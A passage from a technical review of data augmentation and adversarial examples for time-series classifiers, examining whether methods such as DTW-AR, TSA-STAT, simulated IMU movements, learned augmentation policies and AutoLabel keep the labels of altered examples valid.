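| RacketSports | 86% | 86% | 86% | 75% |

DTW-AR never lowered accuracy on these datasets, although most of its gains were small. Random warping lowered accuracy on Epilepsy and ERing. These results are only indirect evidence about the labels, because extra examples can help a network even if some have invalid labels, as the heavily damaged photographs did in DiffAug.

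Accuracy under attack is weaker evidence that the examples stay valid, because Belkhouja and colleagues took the source's label as the correct answer for each attacked series, which is the same assumption the training relies on. After training with DTW-AR, the network gave the source's label to 82% of attacked AtrialFibrillation recordings, but it classified only 42% of the undisturbed ones correctly. A network that recognised the disease shouldn't do so much better on distorted recordings. The attacked recordings may have come from patients who were easier to classify, or the attack may leave a pattern that reveals the source's class.

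The RO-TS experiments used one type of convolutional network on nine datasets and tested it under Gaussian noise, gradient-sign attacks and projected gradient descent. RO-TS was more accurate than adversarial training in most cases. It also beat stability training, which penalises a network for treating a slightly noisy copy of an input differently from the original, on most datasets.

The cleanest of these comparisons changed only the distance used in RO-TS, replacing the alignment distance with Euclidean distance. Under disturbance, the Euclidean version was much less accurate on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, but about equally accurate on Synthetic Control and ArticularyWR. The disturbances were noise and the two attacks, which all change values point by point. None of the tests delayed or stretched a series, which is the kind of change an alignment distance is meant to tolerate.

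*Reliable Machine Learning for Wearable Activity Monitoring* (Hussein, Belkhouja and colleagues, 2022) applies statistical constraints to data from wearable sensors. Its method, StatOpt, aims to prepare a classifier for conditions unlike those in the laboratory, and the paper reports accuracy gains of up to 50%. *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning* (Belkhouja, 2024) includes a test in which the sensor has turned by 180 degrees, and measures how closely StatOpt's generated data resemble the original and the disturbed data. A close resemblance doesn't show that each generated window has the right label.

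The turned sensor also shows that limits on statistics can be too strict. If gravity lies along the turned channel, the channel's mean changes from about 1 g to −1 g, although the wearer moves exactly as before. A tight limit on the mean would exclude this harmless change.

### Same statistics, different class

The six classes in Synthetic Control, a dataset of simulated measurements from an industrial process, include an increasing trend and a decreasing trend. Reversing the short increasing series 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 4, 3, 2, 1. Both series have a mean of 2.5, a standard deviation of 1.12 and a skewness of 0. Their kurtosis and root mean square are also the same, because none of these statistics depends on the order of the measurements. The reversed series therefore satisfies every limit in TSA-STAT, even with $\varepsilon_i = 0$, but its original label, "increasing", is no longer valid.

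TSA-STAT can produce this series. With $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$ throughout, the constants $a_0 = (3, 1, -1, -3)$ turn the increasing trend into the decreasing one. If the target class is "decreasing trend" and the classifier is good, the search favours the reversed series because it gets a high score for the target and has a statistical loss of exactly zero.

This does not show how often the search ends in a reversed trend. Gradient descent might find a weakness of the classifier near the source long before it reverses a whole trend, and the 97% accuracy on Synthetic Control suggests that reversals were too rare to confuse the network. If so, the labels stayed valid because of where the search ended, and the statistical limits would not have prevented a reversal.

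Adding a limit on autocorrelation would exclude most reordered series but not the reversed one, since a series and its reversal have the same autocorrelation. A limit on the average change from one measurement to the next would exclude it, because that change is 1 in the original and −1 in the reversed series. Other classes would need other statistics, and the developer would have to know which ones.

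DTW does better with trends because its alignment path can't go backwards in time. The DTW distance between 1, 2, 3, 4 and its reversal is 8, the same as the point-by-point distance.

### When timing defines the class

DTW ignores differences in timing, so it can miss a change of class when timing defines the class. Suppose a short heart recording contains two beats 0.67 seconds apart, a rate of 90 beats per minute. Moving the second beat to 0.56 seconds after the first raises the rate to 108. If the beats keep their shape and the trace is flat around them, the DTW distance between the two recordings is zero. Under the limit of 100 beats per minute used earlier, the altered recording is "fast", but DTW-AR would still label it "normal". The same problem affects classes defined by the duration of an event, because the DTW distance between a longer pulse and a shorter one of the same height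 is also zero.

The four-point series show why the right measure depends on the task:

| Change to the source | Same class? | Euclidean distance | Change in mean | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse one step later, task is to detect a pulse | Yes | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulse missing, task is to detect a pulse | No | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Peak of a light spectrum at the next wavelength | Possibly not | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
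| Increasing trend reversed | No | 4.47 | 0 | 8 |

The delayed pulse and the shifted spectrum consist of the same numbers, so any distance calculated from those numbers alone is the same for both. If the shifted spectrum represents a different substance, no such distance can correctly indicate whether the original label still holds in both cases.

A common partial remedy is a warping window, which would stop DTW from ignoring long delays by forbidding it to pair measurements more than a set number of steps apart. For the heart recording, a window shorter than the beat's 0.11-second shift would give the change a large DTW distance. But a patient whose rate is already 99 needs only a tiny change to cross the limit, so a window that is safe for one recording can be too wide for another.

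### What the superset theorem implies

Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the set of series within a DTW distance $\delta$ of a source contains every series whose squared Euclidean distance from it is at most $\delta$, along with others. DTW here is the smallest sum of squared differences over all possible alignments of two series. Comparing the series point by point is one of those alignments, so the DTW distance can't exceed the squared Euclidean distance. They present the larger set as an advantage because it gives an attack more candidates to choose from.

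The theorem implies that any series from another class in the Euclidean set is also in the DTW set with the same bound. In the pulse example, both sets contain the flat line when the bound is 1. A search over the DTW set can therefore find every invalid example that a Euclidean search could find, and possibly new ones whose timing is wrong.

A better argument for DTW is that it allows a smaller bound. A Euclidean bound has to be at least 2 to include the delayed pulse, and a bound that large also includes the flat line, whereas a DTW bound just above zero is enough. This works if most of the harmless variation within a class is in timing and classes differ in shape. Belkhouja and colleagues plotted the Synthetic Control series in two dimensions and found that the classes formed clearer clusters under DTW than under Euclidean distance.

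Their own nearest-neighbour results show that this isn't true of every dataset. On Epilepsy, the classifier mislabelled 44% of the test recordings, so the nearest training series under DTW often belonged to another class. A convolutional network classified 95% correctly, so the recordings do contain the information that separates the classes, but DTW doesn't rank the recordings by that information. This fits the proof by Tramèr and colleagues that finding a distance that is always consistent with the classes is as hard as classifying perfectly. The perturbation set might still be safe if the nearest neighbour lies outside the bound that DTW-AR uses.

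### Certificates of robustness

Belkhouja and Doppa also offer a certificate for TSA-STAT, which is meant to guarantee that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every altered series whose mean is close enough to the source's. They report that about 28% of test series in WISDM have a certified limit of at least 1. Taken literally, the guarantee is incompatible with an accurate classifier, because a classifier certified for an increasing trend would have to put a decreasing trend with the same mean in the same class. The proof covers only Gaussian noise with a shifted mean, a much narrower set of changes.

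*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first certificate for DTW. It applies to anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. The defence adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to 1,000 copies of a series and uses the median score. If an attacker moves the series by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$, the new median lies between the $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ percentiles of the original scores, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = r = 0.5$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If even the 16th percentile exceeds the threshold, no change within that distance can suppress the alarm.

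Liu and colleagues then convert $r$ into a DTW limit $e$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the largest difference between measurement $i$ and any measurement within the warping window, $M$ the largest $\Delta_i$, and $R = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$. Then

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M \quad\text{if } r > R,$$

and otherwise $e = 0$. The formula shows where the certificate is weak. Suppose a flat series contains one pulse of height 1, and the window extends four steps in each direction, as in their experiments. Then nine measurements have $\Delta_i = 1$, so $R$ is 3. With 1,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, $r$ can't exceed about 1.2, and the certified limit is zero. The certificate works best for series that barely change within a few steps, and for those a small delay makes little difference under any measure.

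The average certified limits ranged from 0.01 to 0.35, depending on the dataset and the detector. Liu and colleagues also attacked one type of detector with DTW-AR, using a much larger limit of 1. On one dataset, the attack cut the undefended detector's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084. An earlier defence, certified for Euclidean distance, raised the score under attack to 0.761, and the new defence raised it to 0.948. The conversion to DTW can't explain the new defence's higher score, because it only calculates a certificate and doesn't affect the detector's decisions. The gain must come from other differences, such as the use of the median or a step that removes noise.

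This independently confirms that DTW-AR can fool detectors its developers didn't build. It doesn't test whether the labels are valid, because Liu and colleagues assume that a small DTW distance preserves the meaning of a series. That assumption is risky in anomaly detection, since a late heartbeat may be the anomaly the detector should find.

### Newer attacks

Recent work on attacks has not settled on a better measure. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) describes an attack designed to be harder for people to notice. The attack concentrates its changes on shapelets, short segments that are especially useful for telling the classes apart, and makes them in the frequency domain. Being hard to notice doesn't show that a change keeps the label valid, because people can't reliably read most sensor traces. Shapelets, such as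 the impact in a recording of a fall, are also where a change is most likely to affect the true class.

In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) train a second network to produce the whole change in one pass, which is faster than a search. They return to the maximum norm to limit the change. Their network learns to make a two-class classifier give the opposite answer, but they do not check whether that answer has become correct. One of their three datasets is Strawberry, the collection of light spectra, for which a point-by-point limit is at least more sensible than DTW.

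### How to test the labels

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Formulas generate the series in Synthetic Control and in Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, another of TSA-STAT's nine datasets. Software could calculate which class's formula best fits each altered series, or whether none fits. This would give the share of invalid labels without any expert. For heart recordings, software could measure the rate and width of the beats before and after the change, and cardiologists could judge a random sample of the rest without knowing the original labels.

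A fairer comparison of the distances would also help. Each method should use the limit that works best on held-out data, so that a badly chosen Euclidean radius doesn't make DTW or summary statistics look better than they are. The comparison should include random changes within the same limits, to separate the effect of the similarity measure from that of the adversarial search. The test series should include real delays and changes of speed as well as noise. The results should list each class separately, because a few reversed trends could worsen the results for one class without visibly lowering the average.

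The most direct experiment would keep the altered series, correct the labels that the formulas or experts reject, and train again, as Zhou and colleagues did with sentences. If accuracy stayed the same, invalid labels would matter little for these methods. So far, the reported gains in clean accuracy from TSA-STAT and DTW-AR come from the group that developed them, so ideally another group would run the experiment.

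## Can transformations be chosen so that the label survives?

Developers can prevent many invalid labels by limiting how they alter an example. If they know how a signal arises, they can rule out copies that no real event would produce, though a physically possible copy can still belong to another class. Methods that learn suitable alterations from the collected data need less expertise, but they tend to exclude anything unlike those data, which can include the shifts that augmentation is supposed to cover.

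### Altering the movement instead of the signal

Ordinary scaling of accelerometer data also scales the gravity component, which should stay at 1 g. *Physically Plausible Data Augmentations for Wearable IMU-based Human Activity Recognition* avoids this by altering a simulated body and calculating what a sensor on it would measure.

The simulation has four groups of settings: the dimensions of the skeleton, the joint angles over time, the placement of each sensor, and each sensor's noise and constant offset. The researchers start with recordings from real sensors, together with motion capture or video of the same movement. They adjust the settings by gradient descent until the simulated signal closely matches the recorded one. Then they change some of the settings at random and run the simulation again.

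To make a movement larger, the software multiplies the joint angles, so a knee bends more deeply while gravity stays at 1 g. To make it faster, the software plays the joint angles at a higher speed. If $s(t)$ is the position of the wrist, playing the movement $c$ times as fast gives $s(ct)$, and the acceleration becomes

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,s(ct) = c^2\,s''(ct).$$

Doubling the speed of a movement quadruples the acceleration it produces. A swing of the arm that adds 0.2 g at normal speed adds 0.8 g at double speed. Ordinary time scaling would halve the duration of the swing but leave the added acceleration at 0.2 g, which the same movement can't produce at that speed.

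The paper compared simulated changes with the corresponding signal transformations on three datasets, using two types of network. F1 scores were 3.7 points higher on average with the simulated changes, and up to 13 points higher. Each method was scored at its best-performing strength, so the scores are probably higher than a developer would get by fixing the strength in advance. Simulation also reduced the number of volunteers needed. On one dataset, networks trained with simulated changes to two people's recordings did better than networks trained on ten people's recordings without augmentation. With signal transformations, it took recordings from five people to do this.

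The paper did not check the labels directly, and a physically possible movement can still have the wrong label. If the software multiplies the joint angles of a squat by 0.2, a person could do the resulting movement, but it would hardly be a squat. The scaling factors come from the same normal distributions as in ordinary scaling. With a standard deviation of 0.6, about one factor in 11 is below 0.2. About one in 21 is negative, which would bend the knee the wrong way unless the software excludes negative factors.

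Plausible alterations also have to match the shift. In one test, experts had placed the sensors for the training data, but participants attached their own for the test data. The simulation turned each sensor by at most 25 degrees about each axis by default, but the researchers expected larger placement errors in this test, so they added complete flips and turns of up to 90 degrees around the forearm. Simulated placement then gave the largest gain of any method. Simulated changes of speed were just as physically plausible, but they gave inconsistent results and sometimes lowered the score. The success therefore depended on knowing roughly how people would misplace the sensors.

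Simulation seems to work less well when it doesn't start from a recording. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Virtual IMU Augmentation for Low-Resource Human Activity Recognition*, tested IMUGPT, which generates a body movement from a written description of an activity and then simulates the sensor. They trained networks on small sets of real recordings combined with IMUGPT's output, and tested them on people who were not in the training data. F1 rose in three of the nine combinations of dataset and network and fell in the other six.

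Gao and colleagues' own method writes each description to match a real recording, choosing recordings that are unusual for their class or lie in sparsely covered parts of the training data. It also gives less weight to generated windows that look unreliable. It had the highest F1 in all nine combinations, but ordinary rotation, noise and offsets came second in seven. F1 dropped by 0.7 to 3.4 points when the recordings were chosen at random, so the way the method selects them accounts for part of the gain. The method still can't supply movements that no volunteer came close to making.

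### Noise that CERN's beam monitors could record

Limits can also come from measurements of ordinary noise. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. To find the right angle, operators rotate a crystal while one monitor measures particle losses near it and another measures them at the absorber. When the crystal lines up with the beam, losses usually fall at the first monitor and peak at the second. A small network helps operators by classifying windows of this two-channel series.

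Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, divide the noise into a part that both channels share, because they respond to the same beam, and a part specific to each channel. The change to channel $c$ at time $t$ is

$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\,\big(\varepsilon^{\text{com}} u_t + \varepsilon^{\text{ind}} v_{t,c}\big), \qquad |u_t|\le 1,\quad |v_{t,c}|\le 1,$$

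where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of that channel in the window. From the noise in normal recordings, they set $\varepsilon^{\text{com}}$ to 0.10 and $\varepsilon^{\text{ind}}$ to 0.02.

This structure helps protect the label. To imitate an aligned crystal, a change has to lower one channel and raise the other. Only the separate parts can do this, because the shared part moves both channels in the same direction. The separate parts can push the channels at most 0.04 standard deviations apart. A limit of 0.12 on each measurement would allow the same total change per channel but let the channels move up to 0.24 apart.

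The limits have to apply to the signal before preprocessing. The software rescales each window to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then pads it with zeros to a fixed length. If an attack raises a single value after the rescaling, the mean is no longer zero, so no recording could have produced that input. An attack without this restriction appeared to change the network's answer for 90.5% of the test windows. After Fink and colleagues converted the altered inputs back into signals and checked them against the limits, only 23.3% counted as successful.

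They then trained the network further on adversarial examples within the limits. The share of windows for which the attack failed rose from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% when they doubled the limits. Accuracy on undisturbed windows rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of one window out of 296. Since Fink and colleagues compared the result only with the original network, it is unclear whether training on ordinary random noise would have worked as well. The test also used the same kind of noise as the training, so it doesn't show what would happen if, say, one monitor gradually lost sensitivity.

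### Allowed ranges for each class

When the data form a table instead of a series, a developer can restrict each feature to the values allowed for the example's class. Camilo da Silva, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Close to Reality*, extract these ranges from a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree makes a series of tests, such as whether a credit score is at least 600, and the software collects the tests that lead to each class. In their example, approved loan applicants are at least 30 years old, earn at least $45,000, have a credit score of at least 600 and have no more than three children. An evolutionary search then looks for new examples that differ from the source in only a few features, and rejects any that fall outside the ranges, such as one with a credit score of 590.

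The aim here is to enlarge rare classes, not to prepare for input shift. Some existing methods produce impossible values. On a breast cancer dataset, one variant of SMOTE broke the limits about once for every two examples it generated. Across 27 other datasets, the new method had the best average rank for F1 among eight methods, at 2.5 compared with 3.7 for the runner-up.

That ranking included only methods that had stayed within the limits in the earlier tests, so the advantage probably doesn't come from avoiding impossible values. Another SMOTE variant that broke the limits also kept a high F1 score. The new method is also slow, taking about 30 minutes on average, compared with about five seconds for the slowest alternative.

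Learned ranges could even prevent a developer from covering a shift. If every volunteer wore the belt sensor the right way up, the range learned for the vertical channel would exclude every upside-down window. To cover that shift, the developer would have to set the limits from knowledge of the sensor rather than from the recordings.

### Learning to avoid destructive sequences

Two alterations that are harmless separately can ruin an example when combined. For instance, brightening a photograph and increasing its colour saturation can together wipe out the details. Ratner and colleagues therefore train a generator to choose whole sequences of operations. As described earlier, they assume that a sequence may destroy an example but won't move it into another class.

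As in a GAN, a discriminator estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an example is unaltered. If $T_\tau$ applies the sequence of operations $\tau$, the generator learns to choose sequences that make

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau,x}\big[\log\big(1-D(T_\tau(x))\big)\big]$$

as low as possible, which happens when the altered examples pass for real ones. Doing nothing would achieve this too, so a second term rewards distance from the source. The operations can be arbitrary pieces of software with no usable gradient, so the generator learns by reinforcement learning, in which sequences that score well become more probable. None of this requires labels, so training can use unlabelled examples as well.

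Classifiers trained with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels reached 81.5% accuracy using learned sequences, compared with 77.5% using random sequences of the same operations. The method helped most in classifying breast tumours in X-rays as benign or malignant. Ratner and colleagues added operations that cut out a tumour, moved or turned it slightly and pasted it into an image of healthy tissue. Adding these operations to random sequences lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 53.7%, because they often combined badly with zooming and rotation. Adding them to learned sequences raised accuracy from 61.0% to 62.7%.

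The discriminator can detect a ruined picture, but not a convincing example of the wrong class. If scaling makes a fall look just like a sit-down, the discriminator accepts it, and the example keeps the label "fall". Ratner and colleagues relied on experts to prevent this for the X-rays. They left out changes in brightness, for example, because these could alter the correct diagnosis.

The method also discourages large shifts. The researchers tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers on photographs they had rotated, zoomed, sheared or changed in hue. The classifier trained on learned sequences was generally the most accurate, but the one trained on random sequences lost less accuracy, especially under larger changes. They suspect that the generator had learned to avoid those changes. It would probably also avoid simulating upside-down belt sensors, because the discriminator could easily tell the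 resulting windows from the recorded ones.

### Searching for a policy with validation data

Another way to choose alterations is to measure how well the resulting classifier performs. AutoAugment, an influential method from 2018, searches for a policy that specifies which operations to apply, how often and how strongly. It trains a small network with each candidate policy and favours the policies that give high accuracy on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training. If $\phi$ stands for the policy, the search aims to solve

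$$\min_\phi\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{aug}}(\theta;\phi).$$

The experiments with simulated bodies used a version of the method that needed less computation when they combined several alterations. The software started with 810 equally probable combinations and adjusted their probabilities during training to improve validation performance.

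The validation examples are unaltered, so a policy that creates many invalid labels should lower validation accuracy. But average accuracy can still rise if the harm is mostly limited to rare classes. Suppose a policy raises accuracy by 2 points on classes that make up 95% of the validation data and lowers it by 20 points on the remaining 5%. Average accuracy rises by 0.9 points, so this policy scores better in the search. A fall in validation accuracy doesn't prove that labels are invalid either, since augmentation can lower accuracy even when every label is correct.

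Validation accuracy is also a poor guide to coverage if the validation data come from the same setting as the training data. Turned copies of belt recordings then bring no benefit that the search can measure, and they use some of the network's capacity. In the comparison by Mintun and colleagues, AutoAugment helped much less against corruptions than AugMix, which uses random mixtures instead of such a search.

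A small validation set from the new setting would help in choosing transformations. In the simulation study's test with misplaced sensors, the final version of each network was chosen using recordings from four people who had attached their own sensors, and then tested on 11 others. A policy search could use such recordings in the same way, but it would still need accuracy figures for each class to reveal whether invalid labels had damaged particular classes.

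### Different limits for different classes

One policy for all classes has to be mild enough for the most sensitive class. CADDA, a method for EEG recordings of sleep, learns a separate policy for each class. Choosing one of ten operations for each of five sleep stages gives 100,000 combinations, compared with ten for a single shared policy. CADDA therefore replaces this choice with continuous weights and strengths, which it can adjust by gradient descent on the validation loss. TaskAug, a similar method for heart recordings, learns a policy for each diagnostic task, with different strengths for recordings with and without the abnormality.

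A satellite fault detector shows why the class matters. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for faults in reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. In one type of fault, bearing friction rises, and the size of the rise determines how urgent the fault is. Domain experts named amplitude changes as a realistic disturbance for such a system.

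Suppose friction below 11 units is normal, 11 to 13 means urgency level 1, 13 to 16 means level 2, and above 16 means level 3. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores friction from the lubricant.) The developer multiplies each recording by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. A level 3 recording with a friction of 21 ends up between 16.8 and 25.2, so its label stays valid. A level 1 recording with a friction of 12 ends up between 9.6 and 14.4. Its label is valid only for factors between 0.92 and 1.08, so about 58% of its copies have an invalid label.

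A separate range for each class reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A level 1 recording with a friction of 12.9 can grow by less than 1% before it reaches level 2. At level 3, a recording with a friction of 17 drops to level 2 if the factor is 0.9, and only upward scaling is safe for every recording at that level. The developer doesn't need to learn a policy here, because the software can draw a factor between $11/f$ and $13/f$ for a level 1 recording with friction $f$. Learned policies are more useful when nobody can write down such a rule, but then it is also harder to check whether they are right.

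A class-specific policy can also teach the network to associate the transformation itself with a class. If a policy adds noise only to level 3 recordings, the network can learn that noise is a sign of level 3. A validation set without noisy recordings wouldn't reveal this, and the detector would raise false alarms when a sensor became noisier in use. A developer who wants protection against noise therefore has to add noise to recordings from every class where doing so leaves the label valid.

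### Protecting the informative frequencies

SimPSI applies an ordinary transformation and then restores the parts of the signal that seem most important. Ryu, Yoon and colleagues, in *SimPSI*, compute the Fourier transforms of the source and the altered copy, $X_k$ and $X'_k$, and blend them:

$$\tilde X_k = P_k X_k + (1-P_k)\,X'_k, \qquad 0\le P_k\le 1.$$

The preservation map $P$ assigns each frequency $k$ an importance $P_k$. If a transformation deletes a frequency with $P_k = 0.9$, the blend restores 90% of it.

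Ryu and colleagues tried three ways to make the map. The first gives high values to the strongest frequencies, although they warn that signs of heart disease can lie in weak ones. The second uses the gradient of the classifier's output to find the frequencies that affect it most. The third trains a small network to produce a map, aiming for the classifier to do better when the blend follows that map than when it follows a random map or the map's opposite. In an artificial dataset whose information lay in eight known frequencies, the learned map picked out those eight.

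The table shows accuracy on recordings of human activity and of brain waves during sleep, averaged over three runs. The random map assigns importance by chance.

| Method | Activity | Sleep stages |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 94.0% | 80.7% |
| Scaling, shifting and noise | 92.8% | 80.7% |
| With a random map | 94.0% | 80.4% |
| With the learned map | 94.8% | 80.9% |
| Removing frequencies | 93.9% | 81.0% |
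| With a random map | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| With the learned map | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The gains over no augmentation are at most one percentage point, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. A random map did about as well as the learned one when the transformation removed frequencies. Since any map brings the augmented copy closer to the original, much of the benefit may come from milder augmentation rather than from protecting the right frequencies.

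The map doesn't guarantee a valid label either. If $P_k$ is 0.5 at every frequency, SimPSI averages the two series. Averaging a fall with a delayed copy produces the same weak double impact as interpolating between two falls.

Protecting important frequencies can also remove the shift the developer wants to simulate. In the activity data, the learned map mostly preserved the lowest frequencies. For a sensor like the one on the belt, these include gravity, which appears as a constant. If a quarter turn moves gravity from the first channel to the second and $P_k$ is 0.9 for the constant part, the blend puts 0.9 g back into the first channel and leaves only 0.1 g in the second, so the network trains on data in which the sensor appears to have hardly turned. Ryu and colleagues tested on data from the original datasets without adding a shift, so their results don't show how much robustness the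 method preserves.

### Generating examples from stable features

A developer can look for features whose relation to the class stays the same as conditions change, instead of protecting features that are important in the training data. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such features to guide a diffusion model. They divide the training data into groups recorded under different conditions, called environments, and train a network to compress each example into a short code. The network's training loss includes the variance of the average classification loss across environments. This variance is zero if the average loss is 0.3 in each of two environments, and 0.04 if it is 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. Including the variance discourages codes that work well only under some of the conditions.

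The diffusion model then generates new codes. At every step, a gradient guides the code towards the requested class, according to a classifier trained on the stable codes, and towards realistic examples from regions where the training data are sparse. A decoder converts the finished code back into ordinary measurements.

Cao and colleagues' most relevant test uses data from 16 chemical sensors that aged over 36 months. They trained on the first five of ten batches and tested on the last five. Accuracy was 64.8% without augmentation, 66.5% with an ordinary diffusion model and 68.0% with the guided one. Giving more weight to groups of examples that seemed reliable raised accuracy further, to 69.1%. Repeated runs typically differed by about half a percentage point, so the gain from guidance is probably real, though small compared with the remaining errors.

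Cao and colleagues argue that validation data from the old conditions can mislead a developer. When they used validation data to estimate each example's weight, accuracy with the guided examples fell from 68.0% to 62.4%. Without augmentation, the same weighting raised accuracy slightly, from 64.8% to 66.0%, so validation data are not always misleading.

The generated examples' labels depend on the classifier that guides the generation. If this classifier confuses two gases, it can push an example of one gas towards the label of the other and count this as a success. Cao and colleagues assume that the rule linking measurements to classes stays the same, but badly aged sensors can break this assumption. A feature that was stable over the first five batches could also become unreliable in the sixth, and neither the environments nor a validation set from the earlier period would reveal it.

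## Can doubtful labels be filtered, softened or replaced?

Restricting the transformations prevents many invalid labels but not all. When a copy's label is doubtful, a developer can discard the copy, make the label less confident, or look for a better one. Experts are too slow to judge every copy, so most methods use a classifier to decide which labels to trust, often the same classifier that is being trained.

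### Filtering by confidence

A simple filter uses a second classifier, trained only on the collected examples. For each augmented example $x'$ with label $y$, this classifier computes the label's probability $p(y \mid x')$, and the filter keeps the example only if that probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. If scaling has turned a fall into something like sitting down, the classifier might give "fall" a probability of 0.1, and the filter would rightly discard the example.

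But a low probability can also mean that the label is right and the classifier is wrong. This is most likely on shifted inputs, which are the reason for augmenting. Tang's single-sensor classifiers recognised only 19.6% of windows with simulated rotations, although the labels were still valid. A filter that kept only the copies such a classifier got right would discard about four fifths of them, and the network would learn little from the rest because the classifier already recognised them.

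Choosing a better threshold doesn't solve this, because a classifier's confidence also becomes less reliable on shifted inputs. In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier is 90% confident in a group of predictions and gets 75% of them right, the gap is 15 points. For a network trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10, the error was 2.6% on clean images and 15.8% on corrupted ones.

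In *CTW*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023) filter time-series examples before augmenting them. To simulate labelling errors in collected data, they deliberately changed some of the labels in their datasets. Networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples first, which gives those examples a lower loss. CTW averages each example's loss over recent passes and rescales the losses within each class, so that easy classes don't dominate the selection. It then time-warps only the examples with below-average loss. With 30% of the labels wrong, the average F1 score on 13 datasets was 0.786, compared with 0.727 without the filter. In a separate comparison, filtering before warping scored 0.792, while warping everything and then filtering the copies scored 0.784.

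Filtering can help when many of the collected labels are wrong. CTW is weaker evidence that filtering helps with labels made invalid by augmentation, because a correctly labelled source can still produce an invalid copy, and CTW doesn't check the copies. The filter also became less precise during training, probably because the network had memorised some wrong labels and so gave them a low loss.

Developers can limit the damage from filtering by applying it only to transformations that might change the label. For example, if they know that turning the sensor preserves the label, they can keep all the turned copies and filter only the scaled ones.

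### AutoLabel: less confidence in distant copies

AutoLabel, the method of Qin and colleagues, keeps every copy but gives heavily altered ones a soft label. It works as follows:

1. Sort the augmented examples into groups by how strongly the software altered them. For AugMix, the groups depend on the number of operations and the mixing weight. For adversarial training, they depend on the radius.
2. After each pass through the training data, alter some held-back validation examples equally strongly, and compare the classifier's average confidence on them with its accuracy.
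3. If the classifier is overconfident on group $n$, lower the probability $c_n$ that the training labels in that group give to the source's class. If it is underconfident, raise it:

$$c_n \leftarrow c_n - \alpha\cdot \mathrm{ECE}_n\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{conf}_n - \mathrm{acc}_n\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{ECE}_n$ is the calibration error on the altered validation examples and $\alpha$ is a step size. Every $c_n$ starts at 1 and can't fall below the accuracy on its group. The other classes share the remaining probability equally. If the calibration error is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.02, one pass lowers $c_n$ from 1 to 0.997, so large changes take many passes.

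The table shows results on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version. Label smoothing softens all labels by the same amount. "Random radii" means adversarial training with a randomly drawn radius for each example, which AutoLabel also uses.

| Training method | Accuracy, undisturbed | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, undisturbed | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 81.1% | 64.3% | 4.5% | 10.9% |
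| AugMix, label smoothing | 81.3% | 64.6% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| AugMix, AutoLabel | 81.9% | 65.5% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Adversarial training | 71.5% | 58.1% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial, label smoothing | 71.7% | 57.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial, random radii | 74.6% | 59.6% | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial, AutoLabel | 75.8% | 59.9% | 3.7% | 6.2% |

AutoLabel greatly improves calibration, but plain label smoothing achieves most of that improvement. AutoLabel has a much smaller effect on accuracy, about one point with AugMix, and in adversarial training most of the accuracy gain comes from the random radii. On ImageNet, AutoLabel raised AugMix's accuracy from 75.9% to 76.4% on clean images and from 46.1% to 46.5% on corrupted ones.

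Softer labels help more when the alterations are larger. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues let adversarial training on CIFAR-10 change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, about three times the usual limit. Ordinary adversarial training reached 61.6% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 42.6% under attack. Random radii raised these figures to 81.4% and 43.0%, and AutoLabel raised them to 85.2% and 48.5%. We would expect this if larger radii produce more invalid labels, but softer labels can also help by preventing extreme confidence.

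AutoLabel gives the same confidence to every copy in a group, so it can't separate valid labels from invalid ones. Suppose a fifth of the copies in a group have changed class. Even a perfect classifier would match only 80% of the copied labels, so the group's confidence $c_n$ should move towards 0.8. The valid copies would then get too little confidence, and the invalid ones would still get 80% confidence in the wrong class.

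Softening the labels may not be enough to correct the classifier's answer. In the earlier example, 500 scaled falls overlapped with 300 genuine sit-downs, and the classifier learned to give such traces a 62.5% probability of being falls. If the scaled falls had the label "80% fall, 10% sitting, 10% walking", the best probabilities would be 50% for a fall and about 44% for sitting. The classifier would be less confident but still wrong. Its answer would change only if the label gave "fall" less than about 73%.

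### Relabelling from the difference between two sentences

Correcting a label can help more than dropping the example, as Zhou and colleagues found with FlipDA. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) automate this correction for text in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*. A counterfactual here is a sentence edited in a way that may change its class, as when "This movie is great" becomes "This movie is supposed to be great".

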